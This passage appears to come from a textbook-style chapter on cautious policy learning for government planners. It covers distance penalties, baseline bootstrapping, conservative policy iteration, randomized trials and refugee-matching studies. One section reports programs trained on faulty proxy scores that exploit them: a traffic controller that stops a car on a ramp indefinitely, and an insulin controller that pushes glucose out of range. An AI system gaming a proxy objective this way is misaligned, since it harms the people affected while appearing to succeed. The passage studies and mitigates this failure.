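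*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022; revised November 2026) combines data with judgement in a study of Colombian student loans. Students qualified if their exam rank met a cutoff, which differed between regions. If a strict region considers lending to weaker students, the analyst can use data from a more lenient region to see how often such students enrol in college with a loan. Enrolment rates may differ between the two regions, so the analyst measures the difference among students who qualify in both, then assumes that it changes by at most L for each rank below the strict cutoff.

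With 23 regions, this method needs 506 values of L. Zhang and colleagues estimated each one from the slope of the regional difference where they could observe it, then multiplied them all by a common factor between 0 and 4 to see how the recommended cutoffs changed. They advise using expert knowledge to decide which factors are plausible. The estimated gains in enrolment were small, but they persisted when the total number of eligible students had to stay the same. The method assumes that a new cutoff affects only the students whose eligibility changes. This kind of assumption rarely holds for taxes, because people change their behaviour in response to the rates.

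More data can justify a larger change to the policy, but perhaps only a slightly larger one. Under the logarithmic law that Aouad and colleagues proposed for language models, ten times as many comparisons would add about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence.

### Caps, penalties, lower bounds and fallbacks

A hard cap forbids any policy that is more than a fixed distance from the current one. It is easy to write into a law, and it still holds if a coding error produces an enormous false gain. However, it treats all permitted policies alike, no matter how uncertain their gains are.

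With a distance penalty, the planner maximizes the simulated gain minus L · d. It can still make a large change if the simulated gain is large enough, even if that gain is false. In the tax example, an L of 0.002 per point leads to a rate of 68%, and an L of 0.004 leads to 52%. If L is above 0.0066, the rate stays at 30%, because the first extra point of tax adds only 0.0066 to simulated revenue.

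A pessimistic lower bound uses a set of plausible models instead of a single L. For each policy, the analyst calculates the gain over the status quo in every model and records the smallest. The planner then picks the policy whose smallest gain is largest. If no policy improves on the status quo in every model, the planner keeps the status quo. Of the three income models compared earlier, the quadratic one always predicts the least revenue from a tax increase, so the planner would choose that model's best rate, 71%.

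The remaining option is to keep the current policy wherever data are thin and optimize only elsewhere. In the tax example, there are no data for rates above 40%, so the planner would not set rates higher than that.

| Limit on the planner | Rate chosen | Simulated revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| Cap at 50% | 50% | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| Penalty of 0.002 per point | 68% | 0.415 | 0.385 |
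| Lower bound from three models | 71% | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Status quo range where data are thin | 40% | 0.311 | 0.310 |

The penalty does best here because 0.002 happens to be a good value for L. The lower bound still overestimates revenue, since true revenue is below all three models' predictions. Staying within past rates gives the most accurate forecast but the least revenue.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applied a lower bound to a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. The system flags some defendants as likely to commit a violent crime. When the researchers gave such crimes a fairly low weight, the method flagged fewer people, and when they gave them a high weight, it kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were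 too noisy to support a change. In an artificial example where the best rule would have raised welfare by 4.2%, the cautious rule raised it by 2.5%.

### Copying the status quo where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) turned the fallback into an algorithm. The algorithm takes a fixed record of what happened under an existing policy, called the baseline, and counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N, it copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It optimizes the rest of the policy using a model fitted to the record.

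The researchers tested the method on a grid of 25 cells, where a program had to reach the opposite corner and each move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with different records. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the average score, but its worst 1% of runs scored far below the baseline, sometimes even with large records. Some actions appeared in the records only once or twice and looked good by luck. A variant of the method could use rarely tried actions less often than the baseline did, but never more often. Even its worst 1% of runs scored above the baseline on average.

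The main algorithm has a guarantee of the same form as the rule above: the true gain is at least the simulated gain minus an allowance for error. The allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the threshold. On this grid, with a 5% chance of failure, N would have to be about 8 million to reduce the allowance to 0.2, the largest improvement possible. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments, where thresholds of 10 or 20 worked well. A softened version in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) improved both safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

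A planner for epidemic restrictions could use this approach by optimizing its response to familiar infection levels and following the existing rules at unfamiliar ones. The approach is less useful for setting a national tax rate, because any rate outside the historical range has a count of zero.

### Traffic and pandemic planners with a faulty score

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a distance penalty for a planner whose welfare measure is only partly right. They assume that the faulty score and the true one have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which plays the role of the status quo. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own score under the base policy, then

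true gain ≥ (1/r) · [simulated gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation and action. The distance is the square root of χ², and L is √(1 − r²). For example, suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the share of days in lockdown from 10% to 30%. If lockdown and no lockdown are the only situations, the distance is 0.67 and the simulated gain must exceed 0.4 standard deviations. If a policy creates a situation that never occurred before, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

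One test simulates cars joining a highway from a ramp, with a program controlling some of them. The true score penalizes long commutes, but the faulty one rewards high average speed. The base policy imitated a standard model of human driving. Without a penalty for departing from it, the program stopped a car on the ramp indefinitely, which sped up highway traffic but kept the cars behind it waiting.

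The pandemic test used the simulator by Kompella and colleagues described earlier, with a faulty score that left out the political damage from some decisions. The base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used.

The table gives the median true score from five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better, and the traffic scores are in thousands. The three penalties use the chi-squared divergence but compare different things.

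| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Faulty score, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Faulty score, penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Faulty score, penalty on changed situations | −2.18 | −10.68 |
| Faulty score, penalty on both | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True score, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 |

All three penalties prevented the disaster in the traffic simulation, and the best achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true score. In the pandemic simulation, staying close to the base policy avoided most of the harm, but the best penalty in the table achieved only 16% of the corresponding improvement.

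These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the best true score, which a government could not see. In the pandemic test with the penalty on both situations and actions, halving the best strength lowered the score to −27.16, far below the base policy, while multiplying it by 25 gave −12.34, almost the same as the base policy. A government that is unsure how strong to make the penalty should therefore lean towards a stronger one.

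The tests cover errors in the score but not errors in the simulated people. If real people ignored a lockdown that simulated people obeyed, the penalty would not reflect the extra infections, because the program uses simulated situations to calculate the distance between the two policies.

### Deciding what counts as a small change

A policy whose settings are close to the current ones can still produce very different results. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a program controlled insulin doses, and the faulty score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The program gave only slightly less insulin at a time than the base policy, but patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty based only on differences in actions cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement. The limit, like the range check, should therefore cover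 outcomes such as household income or infections as well as settings.

Small changes are also dangerous near a behavioural threshold. Suppose hiding income costs taxpayers 45 coins in fees and risk for every 100 coins they hide. If the tax rate rises from 44% to 46%, taxpayers go from hiding nothing to hiding everything, and revenue falls from 44 coins per 100 to zero. A simulator whose taxpayers cannot hide income would still predict 46 coins, so its error jumps by 46 coins over two percentage points, more than any reasonable L would cover.

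An analyst who suspects such a threshold can add a fixed allowance J for crossing it, so that the simulated gain has to exceed J + L · d. Thresholds are likely at income limits for benefits and at the point where a tax shelter starts to save more than it costs. But the allowance doesn't cover thresholds that nobody has thought of.

The choice of distance measure is also a value judgement. Raising the tax rate by 5 percentage points costs someone with an income of 10,000 coins 500 coins, and someone with an income of 100,000 coins 5,000. The two changes are equal in percentage points, but the poorer person's change is a tenth as large in coins, so a planner with a cap in coins could change poor people's tax rates far more freely. A measure based on hardship might count the poorer person's change as the larger one. The government should choose the measure before it sees which policy each measure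 would lead to, and report the changes for each income group separately.

### When the status quo is a poor anchor

An unjust policy can prevent people from collecting the evidence that would justify changing it. In the Colombian study, no region lent to students ranked below its lowest cutoff, so there were no data on how such students would do with a loan. The method therefore keeps them ineligible, which is no reason to think that the loans would fail. A government could use another policy with known results as its anchor, such as a neighbouring country's, or gather the missing evidence. It should also publish the simulated gain it gives up, because caution hurts the people whom the current rule already harms.

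The guarantees also concern average welfare, so a policy can pass the test while making a minority worse off. To protect a particular group, the government has to apply the test to that group's welfare separately.

Staying close to the current policy makes less sense when that policy is failing. Laroche and colleagues tested their method in randomly generated worlds with better and worse baseline policies. With a very good baseline, only their algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst runs. When the baseline was bad, ordinary reinforcement learning did better both on average and in the worst runs, and falling back on the baseline was too cautious when data were scarce. Past results are also a poor guide to how a policy will perform if it is about to break down, such as a pension scheme that will run out of money in ten years.

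Some good reforms work only if the change is large. Suppose a reform lowers welfare by 2 points regardless of its size, and raises it by 0.5 points for each unit of change. A cap of 3 units would rule it out, because every permitted version does harm. With a penalty of 0.2 points per unit, the reform passes once the change exceeds about 6.7 units. A penalty is therefore better than a cap for such reforms, provided there is good evidence for L at that distance. Switching the side of the road on which people drive is an extreme case, since no safe intermediate policy exists.

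### Changing the policy in stages

If intermediate policies are safe, a government can move part of the way, wait for people to adapt, refit the simulator and then decide on the next step. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of this called conservative policy iteration. Instead of replacing the current policy π with a promising one π′, the program mixes them:

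new policy = (1 − α) · π + α · π′

A mixing weight α of 0.1 means following the promising policy in a random tenth of decisions. Let A be the average advantage of that policy's actions in the situations that the current policy produces. Kakade and Langford prove that the improvement is at least

[α / (1 − γ)] · [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single situation. For small α, the expected gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty with its square, so a small enough step is safe whenever A is positive. The penalty is needed because the new policy leads to different situations. As *Safe Policy Iteration* explains, an estimate made under one policy is a good guide to another when both lead to similar situations.

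The guaranteed steps can be tiny. If scores range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and A is 0.1, Kakade and Langford's formula gives an α of 0.25% and an improvement of at least 0.00125. The guarantee requires a good estimate of A in the real system, and simulator errors could make A look positive when it is not. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the theory to approximate values, partly by using estimates that never exceed the current policy's true value.

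Mixing two tax rates can raise a different amount of revenue than setting a single rate between them. In the tax example, average revenue would be 0.279 if 36% of people paid the 85% rate and the rest paid 30%, but 0.354 if everyone paid 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an intermediate rate is safe.

Changing the rate in stages still works well in the tax example. Suppose the government can move the rate by at most 20 points at a time. After each step, it measures income and how strongly income responds to the tax at the new rate, then draws a new straight line.

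| Current rate | Next rate | Simulated revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.396 | 0.383 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.386 | 0.385 |

The third step reverses part of the second because the new data show that the rate has gone too high. Further rounds would bring it to the true best rate of 67%. Refitting without a cap would also eventually reach 67%, but only after the country had imposed an 85% tax.

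Each step also provides evidence about L. Both steps were 20 points long, but the error was 0.005 in the first and 0.013 in the second. A government should therefore allow for more error than it has seen so far.

The example assumes that the government can measure the response exactly. In practice, one tax change gives a noisy estimate, and other events affect income at the same time. The government also has to wait long enough to see how the response develops. In the earlier example where more people hid their income each year, the higher tax looked better for three years before it fell behind. People may also react to the steps they expect next, for instance by moving savings abroad after the first increase. Their response at that stage would then differ from their response to a permanent 50% tax. The government should decide in advance how long each stage will last and what result would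 make it stop or go back.

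## Pilots and randomized trials before full adoption

When a government changes a tax for everyone at once, it cannot easily separate the effect of the change from that of a recession or other events at the same time. A randomized trial assigns people or places at random to either the new policy or the old one, so that outside events affect both groups alike.

A trial also replaces the simulated agents with real people. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that results from a simulated economy are valid only to the extent that the model is plausible and fits the data. If a tax policy produces a gain in simulation only because the simulated taxpayers cannot hide income, that gain should shrink or disappear in a trial, where real taxpayers can.

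### Designing the trial

The control group should stay under the current policy, since a new tax could easily do better than no tax and still be worse than the current tax.

The evaluators then choose the unit of randomization, which is the person, family or whole town that the lottery assigns. They can randomize individual people when testing reminders to file a tax return. A wage subsidy also affects people who don't receive it, because subsidized workers may take jobs that others would have had, so evaluators should randomize whole labour markets.

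Before anyone sees the results, the evaluators should name one main outcome, the date they will measure it and the rules for excluding data. If they test 20 independent outcomes of a policy that has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Simulated welfare usually includes each agent's utility, which nobody can observe in a real person, so the evaluators need a measurable substitute, such as income after tax or months in work.

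The simulator's builders should publish a prediction for that outcome, with a range. They should simulate the policy exactly as the trial will apply it, with the same duration and restrictions, and state which results would count against the simulator. Predictions for intermediate steps, such as hours worked and income reported, will help locate the error if the main prediction is wrong.

A stopping rule specifies when the trial may end early. If the policy has no effect, evaluators who test for significance five times during a trial and stop at the first p-value below 5% will still find an effect about 14% of the time. They can keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each test. The rule should also set how much harm to participants would end the trial.

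### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two equal groups, or arms, and the evaluators test for a difference at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations, each arm needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. This 80% chance is the trial's power. An effect a third as large requires nine times as many people, so a trial can easily be too small if its designers believe an inflated simulated gain.

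| Effect the designers expect | People per arm | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 80% |

If the simulator predicts an effect of 0.3 and the true effect is 0.1, the trial in the first row will probably find no significant gain, and the government may drop a useful policy. If the trial does find a significant gain, its estimate will be at least 0.21, more than twice the true effect. The designers should therefore base the sample size on the smallest effect that would justify adopting the policy.

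Randomizing towns requires more people, because residents of one town share its employers and its luck. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of participants per town and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between towns. With 100 participants per town and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting an effect of 0.1 then takes about 4,700 people in 47 towns per arm.

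### The AI Economist's test with people

In their 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax from the AI Economist on American workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games of a version of Gather-Trade-Build under four tax policies in random order: no tax, the US-style tax, the Saez tax and the AI Economist's tax. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

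The researchers changed the game to make it playable. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough. Building became the only action that required labour, and each house required 50% more labour than before. People also earned less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three.

The first batch had 58 participants and 57 games. The planner's tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. In simulation, the AI Economist had beaten the Saez tax by 16%. The second batch, with 57 participants and 68 games, compared the taxes by a measure of welfare weighted towards people with few coins, and the planner's tax significantly beat all three alternatives.

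The human test changed the tax policy and the game as well as the agents, so it does not show that replacing the agents with people eliminated the 16% gain. The simulated planner set new rates every tax year, while the human test used one fixed schedule, which Zheng and colleagues describe as merely competitive with the Saez tax in simulation. The human game also lacked trade, and trade may account for much of the planner's lead. To isolate the effect of human behaviour, an experimenter would first have to run the simulated agents in the adapted game under the same fixed schedule.

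The statistics are also weak. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 games in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, because connection problems had spoiled some of them. But productivity is part of the outcome, so this rule could also remove games in which a tax discouraged work. In the first batch, they treated each participant as a separate observation, although all four players in a game shared a score. This probably made the results look more precise than they were. They corrected this error in the second batch by comparing groups.

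People also behaved in ways the agents had not learned. Some blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which contributed to large differences in productivity between games.

### Policies trained on models of human players

Other researchers have trained planners on simulated players that imitate people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game in which four players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player usually starts each round with more money than the other three.

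The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like people who had played the game, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most simulated votes. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a further paid game.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to the amount contributed | 60.8% |
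| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's money contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational simulated players | 57.2% |

The simulation had predicted that the third rule would be the hardest of the standard rules to beat, and it was. When starting wealth was most unequal, it did as well as the learned rule.

The last row compares two ways of building simulated agents. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner the same way, but with simulated players that maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. When starting wealth was unequal, its rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone. With equal starting wealth, voters had no clear preference between the two planners' rules. Rational agents were therefore an adequate substitute for people when starting wealth was equal but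 a poor one when it was unequal, and the researchers needed human players to find this out.

The common-pool experiments described earlier tested a simulator's predictions more closely. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had 160 groups of four play for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four allocation policies. Players received resources from a shared pool and chose how much to return. The learned policy generated about 2.5 times the total earnings of the best standard policy, with less inequality. The spread of outcomes closely matched the spread in simulation, although the simulated players had been fitted to games played without the learned policy.

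The researchers then designed a simpler policy that shares resources equally when the pool is nearly full and otherwise rewards those who return more. The simulator predicted that it would do about as well as the learned policy, and it did with new groups. The researchers then added data from 453 more groups and retrained both the simulated players and the planner, whose objective included only total earnings. The resulting policy led to higher total earnings than the simple one but also more inequality, and participants preferred the simple policy, which they considered fairer and easier to understand.

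These experiments show that a simulator fitted to human play can predict how new people will respond to a new policy in the same game, but not that a simulated economy can predict how people will respond to a tax. Koster and colleagues recruited participants only from the United Kingdom and the United States, and they warn that similar principles may not hold in more complex settings.

### Refugee matching outside the simulator

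Refugee matching has been both re-evaluated with past data and tested in a randomized trial. Bastani and colleagues had shown that the usual evaluation can show a gain of about 60% where none exists. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the gains of their own algorithm from real American placements, using the inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimates described earlier.

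The table shows the estimated gain in employment in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the actual placements.

| Data | Original type of evaluation | Doubly robust | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| All placements in 2016 | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

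The original evaluation does not look consistently too optimistic. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their prediction models were conservative and understated how much refugees differ in where they do best. But the intervals are wide, and the weighted estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points across all the variants they tried. The variants reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

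The Swiss trial provides stronger evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on work with the Swiss migration authority, which places refugees in 26 cantons. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each case (a person or family) either the algorithm's recommended canton or one drawn at random under the usual quotas. Placement officers saw only the canton, not how it was chosen, and followed about 97% of the recommendations. The two arms had separate but identical sets of places, so the algorithm could not improve its results by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

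The main outcome was the share of months in which adults worked during their first three years. The researchers registered it after the trial began but before they received any employment data. Among the first 2,000 cases with complete data, the algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3% to about 24.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

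The migration authority and the researchers had agreed on 2,000 cases without a power calculation. The width of the interval implies that the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 3.1 points or more. If the true effect is 2.2 points, the trial had about a 50% chance of producing a significant result.

An earlier simulation on past Swiss data had predicted that matching would raise third-year employment from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. The closest measure in the trial was individual employment in the 36th month, which rose by 4.6 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 8.5. The predicted gain is outside that interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

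Selection error is one possible cause, but the deployed policy also differed from the simulated one. The simulation had no nationality quotas and placed a whole year's arrivals at once. The deployed algorithm had to respect the quotas, used less information about each refugee and placed cases as they arrived.

The pandemic also affected the results. The algorithm had learned from earlier labour markets, and the estimated effects for people placed in 2020 and 2021 were indistinguishable from zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points, close to the 3.0 the deployed models had predicted. This is encouraging, and the researchers had warned that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they had not planned to compare the two periods.

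Bansak and colleagues also wrote before the trial that finding no gain would not rule out gains from a less constrained version. That is reasonable, but it means the trial could support the method more easily than it could count against it. A numerical prediction for the constrained version would have made a disappointing result more informative.

### Choosing an experiment when the simulator is wrong

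Records from the current policy are sometimes enough to correct a simulator, but in other cases a trial is necessary. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for an operator with many similar units, such as shops, and a simulator that may have become outdated. If a shop sells out, the retailer learns that customers wanted everything in stock, but not whether a larger order would also have sold.

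The operator can do one of four things:

- keep the policy that the simulator recommended;
- update the simulator with the data that the policy produces;
- keep trying other actions in all units;
- try other actions at random in a sample of units for a fixed period.

If nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, using it as it is works at least as well as updating it or running an experiment. Updating it from ordinary data is enough if the data reveal which action is now best and conditions have stopped changing. An experiment can help if the change affects only actions that nobody takes, or if conditions change so fast that updates lag behind.

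The loss from missing a change of this kind grows over time. Suppose an untried policy would outperform the current one by 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. A government that never tries it loses 55 points over ten years and 210 over twenty. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss grows with the square of the time.

Other actions may turn out to be worse, so the operator limits the expected loss from trying them. In a simulation of vending machines, experiments did best in most scenarios where stocking mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines. When demand shifted at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales did best. When mistakes were cheap, no method improved on the original policy by more than a few percent.

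The budget has a weakness when applied to policy design, because the simulator itself calculates the expected loss. If the simulator is wrong about an untried tax, the real loss could exceed the budget. A government should therefore also set a limit based on observed harm.

The experiment should test a policy for which plausible simulators make different predictions. The three income models compared earlier predict revenue between 0.310 and 0.312 at a 40% tax, but between 0.383 and 0.405 at 60%. With equally noisy data, a trial at 40% would need about 170 times as many people as one at 60% to distinguish the models. But the trial at 60% is riskier for participants, so a government might run it in a small area or compensate people who lose money.

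### What a trial can miss

A small trial can miss effects on the whole market. Suppose a pilot coaches 100 of a town's 10,000 workers, and 10 more of them find jobs than would have otherwise. If 8 of those jobs would have gone to other residents, the town gains only 2. A comparison of coached and uncoached workers would still show a gain of about 10, because the 8 losses are spread over 9,900 people. To measure the losses, evaluators can coach different shares of workers in different towns and compare uncoached workers across the towns.

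The separate quotas in the Swiss trial kept refugees in the two arms from competing for places, but they could still compete for jobs with each other and with other residents. Full adoption could also increase the gain, because the algorithm would have twice as many places to assign.

Many effects take years to appear. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two arms was nearly the same through the first year, so a one-year pilot would probably have found no effect. A short trial can also make a bad policy look good. In the earlier example of two taxes, the higher tax raised more revenue over three years but less over five, as more people learned to hide income. To check for adaptation, the common-pool experiment had new groups play three games in a row. Earnings under the learned policy rose from the first game to the third, while those under a standard policy fell.

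People who know that a pilot will end may change when they act. Suppose a government cuts the tax on investment gains from 30% to 20% for two years. An investor who normally realizes gains of 100 coins a year brings forward sales planned for the two years after the pilot, and so realizes 200 a year during it. Annual revenue rises from 30 coins to 40, so the tax cut appears to raise revenue. But the investor then sells nothing for two years, and revenue over the four years is 80 coins instead of 120. In the common-pool game, the researchers limited such behaviour by not telling players the number of rounds and paying them only for rounds up to a random point. A government usually has to announce when a tax cut will end, but it can follow participants for several years afterwards.

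Participants may also try to influence the decision. Companies that want a subsidy to become permanent could hire more people during the pilot, then dismiss them after the vote. Blinding prevented this in Switzerland, since neither refugees nor officers knew which arm of the trial a case was in. A tax trial can't be blinded this way because taxpayers have to know their tax rate.

Some trials would be unethical or illegal. A government can fairly use a lottery to allocate a subsidy it cannot afford to give everyone, but it may not be allowed to tax identical people at different rates. It should not assign people to a policy it expects to harm them. In the Swiss trial, an ethics board waived individual consent because the experiment was part of routine placement and used administrative records. The control group received roughly the placement it would have had anyway. However, a bad placement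 can be hard to escape because Swiss law restricts moves between cantons. This is a strong reason to monitor results for each group during such a trial.

### Updating the simulator after a failed prediction

A trial result below the simulator's prediction may be due to chance. With 175 people per arm, an observed effect of 0.1 is about 1.9 standard errors below a predicted effect of 0.3, so the trial can't rule out either the predicted effect or no effect. With 1,570 per arm, the same gap is 5.6 standard errors, and the simulator's prediction for the trial is almost certainly wrong.

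The next step is to check whether the trial tested the policy that the simulator scored. If officials changed the policy, the builders should rescore the version that people experienced, including any exemptions and delays. The old Swiss simulation, for example, scored a policy with fewer restrictions than the one in the trial.

If the gap remains, the intermediate predictions can help find the cause. Suppose a simulator predicts that raising a tax from 30% to 50% will reduce average income from 100 coins to 90, so revenue per person will rise from 30 coins to 45. In the trial, revenue rises only to 38 because people report an average income of 76. If employers' records show that people still earn an average of 90, they are hiding 14 coins each on average, and the builders should add tax evasion to the simulator. Making the simulated agents work less would also reproduce the trial's revenue,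 but the planner might then recommend a lower tax when better enforcement would be more useful.

Multiplying all simulated gains by the same fraction is a poor fix because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The builders should correct the cause of the error and check that the simulator still fits earlier data. If they cannot find the cause, they should increase the estimate of model error that they use to shrink future simulated gains.

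The planner can then search for a new policy, but that policy needs its own trial because the first trial's data are now part of the simulator and can no longer provide an independent test. Both teams that trained planners on human play followed this cycle, testing each new policy on people whose behaviour had not influenced it.
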